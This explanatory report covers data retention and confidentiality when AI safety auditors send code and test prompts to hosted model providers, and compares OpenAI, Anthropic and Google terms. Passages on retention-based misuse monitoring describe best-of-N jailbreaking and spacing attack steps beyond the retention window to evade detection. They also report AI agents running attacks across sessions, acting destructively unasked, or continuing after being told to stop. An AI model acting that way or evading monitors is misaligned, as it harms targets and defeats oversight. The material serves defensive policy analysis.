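# Confidentiality when AI safety audits rely on outside model providers

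## What an outside model provider sees during an AI-assisted audit

An AI safety audit examines an AI system, and often the company behind it, for faults that could cause harm, such as a safeguard that users can bypass with carefully worded prompts or a server from which a thief could copy the model. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". This access covers model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Much of this material is text, and auditors can now use a second AI model to read some of it. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI released tools that search a company's code for vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The second model often runs on another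 company's computers, so auditors have to send the material there.

The audited organisation is the company, laboratory or project under examination. The auditor is the person or firm responsible for the examination, and may be inside or outside that organisation. The auditing model reads the material and helps the auditor find faults. It is separate from the model under test, if the audit concerns a model. A hosted model is one that people use over a network, on servers they do not control. When the auditing model is hosted, the company that runs it is the provider, and it receives whatever the auditor sends. A cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) may also operate between the auditor and the model's developer, offering the developer's model from its own data centres.

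Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running models without exposing data, describes three parties: a model owner, a service provider and a "data owner" who wants to keep inputs and outputs from the other two. In an audit, the data owner's role is often split between two parties. The audited organisation bears the loss if its code leaks, while an outside auditor may hold the account with the provider and have accepted the provider's terms.

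Depending on the model and the date, a cloud host may see an audit's prompts and outputs in addition to the model's developer or instead of it. When AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could not run it until they switched on a setting that let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. AWS now marks that setting as legacy. AWS's *Data retention* guide describes another setting, under which AWS staff review content for certain models and the model's developer receives none of it. On Microsoft's Foundry service, requests to Claude went on to Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*. The scanning tool and the model can also come from different companies. For example, Socket's *codex security* listing includes a command that runs OpenAI's scanner with an Anthropic model through the reseller OpenRouter.

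### The path of one file

Suppose an auditor has a copy of a private repository on a laptop and wants to examine the file that checks passwords. The auditor opens the repository with a coding agent, a program in which a model works through a task by running commands and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that follow in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, and other agents work in much the same way.

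1. The auditor types an instruction, say to look for ways around the login check. The agent software on the laptop combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the name of the working directory, and sends this prompt to the provider.
2. The model's first reply is a request to run a command. In the code-audit example in Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, that command lists the files in the repository. The laptop runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
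3. A later reply requests the password file. The laptop prints the file with an ordinary command such as `cat`, adds the full text to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again over an encrypted connection.
4. The provider's servers decrypt the prompt, cut the text into tokens (the word fragments a model works on) and run the model. They need the plain text for this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that methods for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for models of this size.
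5. After more rounds the model produces a message instead of a command: the check accepts an empty password under one condition, on these lines. The finding travels back to the laptop. The provider's servers wrote it, so the provider has had it too.

Whatever the agent opens becomes part of a prompt, whether or not the auditor meant to share it. So does the output of every command it runs, including test logs, error messages, database queries, and the history of past edits. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the agent can run any command the user could and can see uncommitted changes and recent commits. Speedscale, a company that sells traffic-testing software, recorded what Claude Code transmits and found directory listings and file contents. If the agent runs a build script that prints a database password, the provider receives the password. An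 auditor who wants to limit disclosure therefore has to limit what the agent can access, because a list of approved files does not stop an agent that can run commands from reading other files.

Other products copy the whole repository before analyzing it. OpenAI's hosted scanner, Codex Security, makes a temporary copy in an isolated container and may analyze it for several days, SiliconANGLE reported. Claude Code's web version also clones the repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. The provider therefore holds every file, including those the model never opens.

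Claude Code also stores a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's machine, for 30 days by default, so an outside auditor's laptop accumulates pieces of every client's code.

### What each kind of material gives away

Source code makes up the bulk of what most audits send to the model provider. It reveals how a company's products are designed, and an attacker who obtained it could search it for weaknesses. It also tends to contain material included by accident, such as access keys.

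System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a user's conversation, are short and easy to overlook, but they often describe a product's safeguards. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, points out that safeguards are easier to bypass when their details leak. Test prompts, the inputs an evaluator uses to probe a model, lose their value once the model's developer can train on them. Some are also dangerous, because a set that measures skill at cyberattacks may have to contain usable attack material.

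Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable item and the least likely to reach the provider in full. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, while a prompt of 100,000 tokens is well under a megabyte. Even if weights were sent as text, a language model could do little with them.

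An agent that runs on the same system as the weights still sends its outside provider a good deal of information about the model. This conclusion rests on the design of the agent loop, not on recorded traffic. To load the model, the agent reads a configuration file that gives the number, type and size of its layers. To investigate the model's behaviour, the agent may print activations, the intermediate values that the model computes while it processes an input. Evaluation logs contain transcripts of the model's answers, and a fault in the training code may lead the agent to print samples of training data. Bucknall and colleagues list architecture, activations and training data among the things that developers have reason to keep secret. Architecture can show a rival how to get the same performance from less computing, activations may help someone reconstruct the model, and training sets can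 contain users' private data, which privacy law protects. A configuration file discloses much of an architecture in a few dozen lines, but a handful of printed activations is not nearly enough to copy a model.

The provider also sees the audit's findings. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the guide to its hosted scanner, describes findings with fields for the file and line range, the evidence, and how an attacker would reach and exploit the fault. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* describes similar pages with code excerpts, call paths and the output of validation tests. OpenAI's scanner also writes a threat model, which can capture what the system "trusts, and where it is most exposed", according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. A thief who stole a list of unfixed faults could start exploiting them at once, while one who stole only two million lines of code would still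 have weeks of work ahead, though AI models have shortened it.

A theft from F5, a maker of network equipment, illustrates the risk of storing information about vulnerabilities. A group with ties to a nation-state took such information along with part of the source code of F5's BIG-IP products, according to the US cybersecurity agency's emergency directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). *Data breach on the BIG-IP platform of technology company F5*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, notes that some of the information concerned unpublished faults that F5 was still working to mitigate. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US agencies, gave cloud companies one week to patch or otherwise protect affected devices. The intruders broke into F5's own systems and no AI provider was involved, but a provider that stores findings for many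 clients holds the same kind of information about each of them.

### Training, storage and access

Companies that promise confidentiality may mean any of several things. *Same model, three sets of rules*, a guide by the log-management company Axoflow, treats training, retention and confidentiality during processing as independent of one another, and providers' own documents support this.

Anthropic does not use what commercial customers send to Claude Code to train later models unless they opt in. For personal accounts, this depends on a setting. If an auditor runs even one session from a personal subscription, the material in that session may therefore be used for training.

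Retention is the provider's storage of prompts and outputs after answering a request. A ban on training does not shorten it. Anthropic's commercial customers who are covered by such a ban still have a standard retention period of 30 days. Some providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a contract setting that prevents them from storing prompts or outputs after processing, with listed exceptions. ZDR may not cover all of a provider's products. Claude Security, for example, does not support it. That service tracks each finding until someone fixes it, which would be hard to do without storage.

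Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves the prompt readable while the model runs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's staff cannot review ZDR customers' content, but that automated safety systems evaluate each interaction. This matters for audits because misuse detectors look for content such as exploit code, which audit prompts can contain. Most of these assurances are promises about how the provider will behave. A secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, would replace the promise with a technical barrier.

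### Exposure in two directions

Like the audited organisation, evaluators have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues describe the problem using sets. For a model owner *M* and an evaluator *E*, let *P* be what each wants to keep private and *R* what each needs from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty, meaning each side needs something the other wants to withhold.

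An evaluator who tests a proprietary model over a network sends every secret test prompt to the model's owner, whose servers have to process it. If test questions end up in training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld the fully private set, which Bucknall and colleagues attribute to the risk of exposing those problems to OpenAI.

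An evaluator who uses a hosted model to draft test prompts or grade transcripts reveals the test set to that model's provider, which may have no connection with the model under test. Self-hosting, which means running the auditing model on machines that the auditor or the audited organisation controls, prevents this disclosure but doesn't change what the provider of the model under test sees. If one company owns both models, it receives both the test questions and the reasoning behind the grades.

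Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a developer to share directly with auditors. The auditors would not see the original information, but the model would still have to process it, so the benefit depends on who runs the model.

### How much stands at the provider

How large a copy does the provider hold at any moment? Under plain assumptions the arithmetic is short. Take a codebase of 2 million lines at 10 tokens a line, or 20 million tokens. The auditing agent reads 2 per cent of it each day: 40,000 lines, 400,000 tokens, perhaps 100 files of 400 lines. The provider deletes each prompt a fixed number of days after it arrives. Once the audit has run for longer than that, each day's new material replaces a day's worth of deletions, and

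standing copy ≈ daily volume × days retained.

If an agent reads 400,000 tokens a day from a 20-million-token codebase, a provider that retains data for 30 days will hold 12 million tokens. That is 60 per cent of the codebase if the agent never reads the same file twice. Agents do reread files, however, and if each day's 2 per cent is a fresh random sample, the provider will hold about 45 per cent of the codebase (1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>).

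| Days retained | Standing copy (tokens) | Share of codebase, no rereading | Share of codebase, random rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 million | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | 2.8 million | 14% | 13% |
| 30 | 12 million | 60% | 45% |
| 90 | 36 million | 100% from day 50 | 84% |

Halving the daily volume of data sent to the provider reduces the provider's standing copy as much as halving the retention period. Auditors can reduce the volume on their own by narrowing what the agent may read, but they need the provider's agreement to shorten retention. After the audit stops, the copy shrinks to nothing over one retention period, unless an exception applies.

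Raw traffic is far higher than these figures. Codex resends the entire conversation at each step, and Bolin confirms that the total sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. In a session that opens 25 files of 4,000 tokens one at a time, the first file is sent 25 times and the last one once, for 1.3 million tokens in all. Four such sessions a day produce 5.2 million tokens of traffic for 400,000 tokens of code. The repetition is partly a privacy measure. OpenAI could avoid it by storing the conversation, but that would conflict with ZDR. Confidentiality depends on how much distinct material the provider receives, so an auditor who estimates exposure from the provider's token bill will overstate it, in this example by a factor of 13.

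Audits also don't always read code at a steady daily rate. Claude Security begins with a deep baseline scan of everything in scope and then concentrates on changes. A provider that kept the prompts from such a scan for 30 days would hold nearly the whole codebase for the first month, even if the agent read little afterwards.

The formula doesn't cover findings, because a hosted scanner keeps them as long as the faults stay open. A hundred findings of 1,000 tokens each total 100,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 12 million in the example, but an attacker would want them first.

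## OpenAI's API data controls applied to an audit

How long a provider keeps an audit's prompts depends on the contract and on which features the auditor uses. Auditing tools usually reach a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses on the provider's servers that software sends requests to. Each address, or endpoint, handles one kind of request, such as answering a prompt or storing a file. OpenAI publishes storage rules for each API endpoint, and the rules described here applied in late November 2026.

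Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer has opted in, but it does store the data for two purposes.

### Abuse monitoring logs and application state

An abuse monitoring log is a record of prompts and outputs that a provider keeps to detect misuse. OpenAI's logs may also contain information derived from the prompts, such as the results of automated classifiers. By default, OpenAI logs almost all use of its API and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm".

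Application state is data that a provider stores so that a feature works, such as an uploaded file or a conversation that the customer can resume. It has its own retention period, separate from the log's, so one request can leave two copies. The Responses endpoint, which answers prompts and can run tools, stores each response for at least 30 days by default. An auditor can prevent this second copy without asking anyone by setting the `store` parameter to false in each request, but this doesn't affect the log.

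A customer needs OpenAI's prior approval to use either of the two controls that keep its content out of the abuse monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from the logs on every endpoint, apart from rare cases involving images and files, but does not change what is stored as application state. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) excludes the same content and also forces `store` to false on the endpoints that answer prompts, even when a request asks for storage. ZDR therefore gives an auditor some protection against a badly written script. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, a script that omits `store` still leaves its responses on OpenAI's servers for a month or more.

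Customers apply through OpenAI's sales team and must accept additional requirements, including responsibility for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. The data-controls page gives no criteria for approval, so an auditing firm would be wise to get approval before promising a client anything about retention. Even after the firm is approved, an administrator can choose a different control for each project, or choose "None" to switch the controls off. A client who wants evidence should ask to see the setting for the project that handles its audit.

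Admission to Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, does not itself grant zero data retention. Participants may not extend their access to third-party customers or outside users. These terms suit a company that audits its own code, but a firm that audits other companies' code would have to ask OpenAI whether client work qualifies.

### The endpoints one audit would use

Suppose an outside firm uses an OpenAI model to audit a company's customer-service chatbot. The company supplies the source code, some design documents and 5,000 test prompts. The firm has zero data retention (ZDR) with OpenAI. The table lists the endpoints OpenAI offers for each task.

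| Task | Endpoint | Application state | Eligible for ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and report faults | `/v1/responses` | At least 30 days by default; none under ZDR, with exceptions | Yes |
| Upload design documents | `/v1/files` | Until deleted | No |
| Build a searchable index of them | `/v1/vector_stores` | Until deleted | No |
| Save test prompts and grading rules | `/v1/evals` | Until deleted | No |
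| Run thousands of prompts as one job | `/v1/batches` | Until deleted | No |
| Train a model to grade answers | `/v1/fine_tuning/jobs` | Until deleted | No |
| Give a long task to a hosted agent | `/v1/agents` | Until deleted | No |

ZDR reduces the amount of code retained in the earlier example from 12 million tokens in a 30-day log to almost none. It protects the test prompts less well, because OpenAI's evaluations endpoint is among those that keep copies. ZDR keeps content sent to ineligible endpoints out of the abuse monitoring log, but it does not disable those endpoints, and they can still store application state. A firm could therefore have ZDR switched on throughout and still leave the whole test set stored with OpenAI.

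Saved evaluations can hold more tokens than the code in the 30-day log. If each test prompt has 200 tokens, each answer 500 and each grader's comment 100, one run of 5,000 prompts produces 4 million tokens. Ten runs stored in full come to 40 million, more than three times the 12 million tokens of code in the log. The log's contents would expire within a month of the audit's end, but the saved evaluations have no expiry date.

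The auditing firm therefore has to delete them, because the account belongs to the firm and the client can't log in. Files are easier to manage than evaluations, because the firm can set an expiry date when it uploads them. Search indexes take longer to disappear. OpenAI keeps them indefinitely unless the customer deletes them, and removes them from its servers 30 days after that. If an audit contract requires deletion "on completion", an index deleted that day would miss the deadline by about a month.

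The firm can avoid most of this storage by doing more of the work on its own machines:

- It can put a document's contents into a Responses request instead of uploading the document to the file store.
- It can use the embeddings endpoint, which turns passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and is eligible for ZDR, and then keep the search index locally.
- It can store the test prompts and grading rules in its own files and send them one at a time with a script, though it then loses the discount for batch jobs.

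Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, is harder to move away from an outside provider. The firm would need an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can download and run.

When the firm does leave data at OpenAI, encryption reduces some of the risk. *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI's general statement for business customers, describes default encryption of stored data and an option, Enterprise Key Management, that lets customers control the keys. This option covers application state and works with key services from AWS, Google and Microsoft. It helps protect against a thief who copies stored files, but the servers that run the model can still read prompts.

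Clients outside the United States may also ask where the data is stored and processed. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region, but in most regions the choice only determines where data is stored. A British client's files can be stored in the United Kingdom while OpenAI runs the model in another country. Processing within the region is available in the United States and Europe, and for a few models in the United Arab Emirates. Customers need approved retention controls for every region except the United States, and OpenAI charges 10 per cent more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

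Regional storage also does not cover what OpenAI calls system data. This includes the schema, or template, that a customer sends to get answers in a fixed format. An auditor who writes a template for findings should keep the client's name and the names of its internal systems out of the field labels.

### Caches, containers and outside tools

Even under ZDR, OpenAI may keep encrypted data from a plain request for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. This data comes from prompt caching, which saves the intermediate numbers a model computes from a prompt so that it can skip that work when the next prompt begins the same way. Coding agents benefit greatly because their prompts repeat so much. The model can continue from the saved numbers as if it had just read the prompt, so they carry the prompt's content even though they aren't text. For GPT-5.6 and later models, customers can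 set a minimum cache lifetime, but this does not shorten the 24-hour maximum. In the running example, the cache would cover at most one day's reading, or 2 per cent of the codebase.

When a request runs in the background, OpenAI keeps the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it.

Hosted containers, the temporary computers on which OpenAI lets a model run commands, can hold much more. Files in a container last until the container expires or the customer deletes it. If the auditor asks the model to build and test the client's software there, the auditor may have to copy the whole repository into the container, including files that an agent on the auditor's laptop would never open.

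Outside tools can pass confidential information to companies with which the client has no agreement. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model query services such as a database or an issue tracker. If the model looks up a suspected fault on an MCP server, the server's operator receives the query, which might name the component and describe the weakness. The operator's retention policy applies to that query, whatever the auditor has agreed with OpenAI. Likewise, anything a hosted container sends over the network is subject to the recipient's retention policy. The auditor would have to check each service's terms before the audit starts or leave it disconnected.

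### Exceptions to ZDR

OpenAI scans submitted images and files for child sexual abuse material. If a classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even under zero data retention (ZDR). An audit of source code is unlikely to trigger this rule, but an audit of an image generator's safeguards could. The auditor may send the generator's outputs to the auditing model for grading, and a classifier can flag a lawful image by mistake.

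Legal requirements can also override a deletion schedule, as when a court orders a company to preserve its logs.

OpenAI reserves two further rights against customers who already have ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. The first, Safety Retention, lets it make particular models ineligible for those controls for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. Retention of the customer's other content does not change.

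This right matters more to safety auditors than to most customers, because a classifier that sees only the text may struggle to tell their test prompts and exploit code from a real attack. The content most likely to be flagged is therefore also what the client would least want an outsider to read. Most ordinary code audits should not meet OpenAI's condition of severe risk, but an audit of a model's knowledge of biological or cyber weapons is more likely to.

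OpenAI does not state that severe risk is a condition for using the second right, Private Retention. It can keep all of a customer's content for the affected models in encrypted logs, but its staff may not review the logs unless the law requires it. Automated systems check them using Private Safety Processing, a technique OpenAI designed to find patterns across related requests. Private Retention creates the larger store, so a client worried about theft might object to it more than to Safety Retention. A client would object more to Safety Retention if its main worry were OpenAI's employees reading about its unfixed faults.

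In both cases OpenAI gives the affected customer written notice in advance. When an outside firm holds the account, the notice goes to the firm, and the client will learn of it only if the firm passes it on. The audit contract therefore needs to require the firm to do so, preferably before it sends OpenAI anything more.

### Default terms at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's rules depend on the model. Its *Covered Models* page gives that name to the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos lines, which have their own 30-day retention rule. The terms described here apply to Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

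For those models, Anthropic's published statements are hard to reconcile. *How long do you store my organization's data?* (June 2026 version) says Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention* (November 2026 version) describes conversation content as "not retained by default", but it also calls 30 days "standard data retention" and offers zero data retention (ZDR) as a separate arrangement, which would add little if Anthropic already stored nothing. An auditor without a ZDR agreement should plan for 30 days of retention.

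ZDR at Anthropic has gaps much like OpenAI's. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire, batch jobs stay for 29 days, and containers in which the model runs code can keep data for up to 30 days. Hosted agents and Anthropic's connector for MCP servers are also ineligible. The API still lets ZDR customers use all of these features, whereas most customers who handle health records under US privacy law get an error if they try to use an ineligible feature. Auditors would benefit from a similar block, but they currently have to build one into their own software. They also have to avoid testing prompts in the Claude Console, Anthropic's web interface for developers, because ZDR doesn't cover it.

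Anthropic keeps flagged content the longest. If its automated systems flag a session as a violation, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. ZDR does not prevent it from keeping the content. A bug report can also extend retention, because Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

Google sells access to its Gemini models through a developer API and through Google Cloud's agent platform for businesses, and the two have different terms. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), the developer API's paid tier logs prompts and responses for "a limited period of time" to detect misuse, but the terms don't specify how many days. On the unpaid tier, human reviewers may read what customers submit and Google may use it to improve its products, except for customers in the European Economic Area,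 Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google tells users not to submit confidential information to the unpaid tier, which rules it out for client code.

The developer API also keeps a second set of logs for the customer's own use. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, this logging is on by default for the Interactions API, Google's newer interface for agents. Since 26 October 2026 it has also been on by default in new projects that use the older interface. The logs last up to 55 days unless the project's owner chooses a shorter period or turns them off. A separate setting gives up to 50 per cent off the price of some models in return for letting Google use the data to improve its products and AI. If an engineer turned this setting on to save money, Google could use the client's material for those purposes.

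On its cloud platform, Google logs prompts to most Gemini models only when a classifier detects suspicious activity, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google more commonly stores data for speed and convenience. Its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes caches that last up to 24 hours, some of them on disk. Customers can turn these caches off themselves.

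| Service and date of terms | Routine log of prompts and outputs | If flagged as possible misuse | Also stored by default | What the customer can turn off alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Responses, at least 30 days | Stored responses |
| Anthropic API, models that are not Covered Models, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Nothing more for plain requests | Nothing; ZDR needs Anthropic's agreement |
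| Google developer API, paid tier, March and November 2026 | "Limited period" | No period given | Project logs, up to 55 days | Project logs |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models, October and November 2026 | None | Prompts, up to 90 days, unless exempt | Caches, up to 24 hours; conversations in the Interactions API | Caches and stored conversations |

Google Cloud has the lightest defaults for an auditor with a master agreement. But if a small firm is on standard online terms, Google Cloud can keep its flagged prompts three times as long as OpenAI keeps ordinary logs. None of the four services trains on paid API traffic unless the customer agrees.

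Some of the differences come from design choices more than technical need. A provider has to store a batch job until it runs, but Anthropic deletes batch data after 29 days, while OpenAI doesn't delete it unless the customer acts. Google's CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes faults in code, has to save snippets of source code to resume a long scan. Google deletes the snippets within seconds of the scan's end and the rest of the session's record seven days after the session began. OpenAI could presumably put a similar limit on saved evaluations.

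Buying a model through a different company can also change the terms. Google Cloud sells OpenAI's GPT models, and for the Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna lines Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Both Google and OpenAI run automated checks on those logs, and a project needs OpenAI's approval to be exempt. A firm whose master agreement exempts it from routine logging with Gemini would become subject to this logging if it switched to one of these models, even in the same account. Google's own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), which security auditors might well prefer, also has a 30-day log, but Google stores it inside the customer's environment and its staff do not review it for customers with master agreements.

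## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the alternatives to it

Anthropic does not offer its ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) terms on its most capable models, the ones a security auditor is most likely to want. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began storing every prompt and output from them for 30 days. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available with added safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Mythos is open only to approved partners. Anthropic classes both as Covered Models and has since added the 5.1 versions (31 August) and the 5.2 versions (9 November).

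Customers objected, and OpenAI advertised an alternative. Within three months of the launch, Anthropic announced a way for customers to hold the stored text themselves.

### How the rule works

The rule changed little for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule is aimed at organisations with zero data retention, whether they buy from Anthropic or through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a note the research firm Forrester published the day after the launch, said the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Those agreements still held for older models, but customers had to turn on retention before they could use the new ones.

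The switch applies to a whole workspace, a division of a customer's account with its own settings. Anthropic does not allow ZDR in any workspace with access to a Covered Model. An auditor who enables Fable for one problem therefore loses ZDR for everything else in that workspace, including requests to Claude Opus 5.5. The auditor can avoid this by putting Fable in its own workspace. On Microsoft's Foundry service, avoiding it requires a separate Azure subscription.

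Where the stored text is held depends on which service the auditor uses. It stays with AWS under Amazon Bedrock and in Google Cloud under Google's Agent Platform. Anthropic holds it for direct customers and for customers of Claude Platform on AWS, so a client's code may be stored by either AWS or Anthropic, depending on which AWS product the auditor uses.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. When automated systems flag something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of access.

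Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, with two exceptions. The June wording, preserved in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, exempted data that was "part of a safety investigation" or that the law required Anthropic to keep. Anthropic has since widened the first exception to anything its automated systems have flagged, although its list of Covered Models still refers to a safety investigation. This affects audits because a classifier can flag exploit code without anyone deciding to investigate. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a September analysis from DeepLearning.AI, treats Anthropic's general two-year limit for flagged content as applying to these models too. Auditors should plan for the wider exception and the two-year limit.

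### The argument for storing prompts

Anthropic argues that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose the safeguards stop 199 variations in every 200, and each variation succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is then 1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or about 78 per cent. If requests are retained, a system can compare them and easily detect that they are nearly identical, which is impossible if each request is judged alone and then deleted.

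Larger operations leave even less evidence in each request. Anthropic cites state espionage and data extortion, where the steps may be spread over many sessions and accounts. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers have stolen business customers' login credentials. A thief with a stolen key can send requests that look ordinary individually and stand out only when compared with the account's usual traffic. Monitoring the account's traffic might also catch an AI agent that has begun to act destructively without anyone asking it to.

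Anthropic has some evidence that serious attacks span sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from the company's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation is weaker evidence for a 30-day archive, because Pogorelec does not report whether stored prompts led to its discovery.

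Anthropic has not published how it arrived at 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing that the period has to be 30 days. An attacker who knew the retention period could space the steps of an attack more than 30 days apart.

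Detection over time does not necessarily require the full text either. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour across time unless it remembers something. It could keep a running risk score for each account. Full text is more useful when investigators learn of a new kind of attack, because they can search old traffic for it, whereas an old score reflects only what the system was looking for at the time. But to give investigators this convenience, the provider has to store the customer's code for a month.

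In a risk report published in mid-August, Anthropic wrote that its decision to require retention "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". In the same passage, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic warned of real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", and called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The rule had been in force for two months by then, so Anthropic had probably already heard complaints from customers. A company's stated safety motive is more believable when it accepts lost sales, but that is little evidence of whether a less intrusive measure would have worked.

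### What customers objected to

Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. When a company lets a new supplier store sensitive data, it may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. These duties arise because a copy is stored, however carefully Anthropic guards it.

Human review was a separate problem because a bank or law firm may have rules about who can see privileged legal documents or non-public financial information. Its own reviewers have the clearance and training that an Anthropic employee lacks. Customers told Anthropic that a person should check the flags, but that it had to be one of their own reviewers.

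According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, did the same in June. The foundation chose not to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Any auditor with a secret test set would share this concern.

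### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's revision

On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR on its frontier models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). It accepted the premise of Anthropic's rule, that the most serious risks are not always visible in one interaction. Its examples included people who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or pass off threats as research, and agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop. But OpenAI disagreed with the remedy. In its view, automated systems could look for patterns across requests without its staff seeing any of the content, and compulsory storage by the provider would conflict with customers' security duties and their promises to other people.

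The timing of the announcement suited OpenAI commercially. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites the Wall Street Journal's interpretation that OpenAI was trying to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, and a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. OpenAI promised a technical white paper and the start of a rollout in September. Until then, nobody outside the company could check how the system worked.

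A day later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, customers would still have to keep 30 days of data but could do so on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic had been developing the option with regulated businesses for months, so it was not just a response to OpenAI.

Anthropic announced the plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. The company said it had worked with more than 100 customers, including Mastercard, Visa and KPMG, and with a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security cautioned that these were self-selected large buyers, not a sample of the market. EFS may suit smaller audit firms less well.

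Both designs had moved beyond announcements by December. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic states on its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that it checks each applicant's eligibility and that applying does not guarantee admission.

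In late November OpenAI listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" among its API controls and referred customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper. To use it, customers have to configure storage they control and meet other technical and operational requirements. Ordinary ZDR remained listed as a separate option.

### How each design handles a request

The banks' group had asked Anthropic who would hold the data, who would hold the keys, what data automated review could access, and when a person could view it. With all its options switched on, EFS works as follows.

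1. The auditor's software sends a prompt, and Claude reads it in plain text and answers. Safeguards screen the individual request, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
2. The service transfers the prompt and output to a storage account that the customer controls, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud host keeps a copy after the transfer.
3. The customer's own keys encrypt the stored text. The customer also decides who may open it and keeps a log of access.
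4. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments the cloud host runs these systems and the data stays within its environment.
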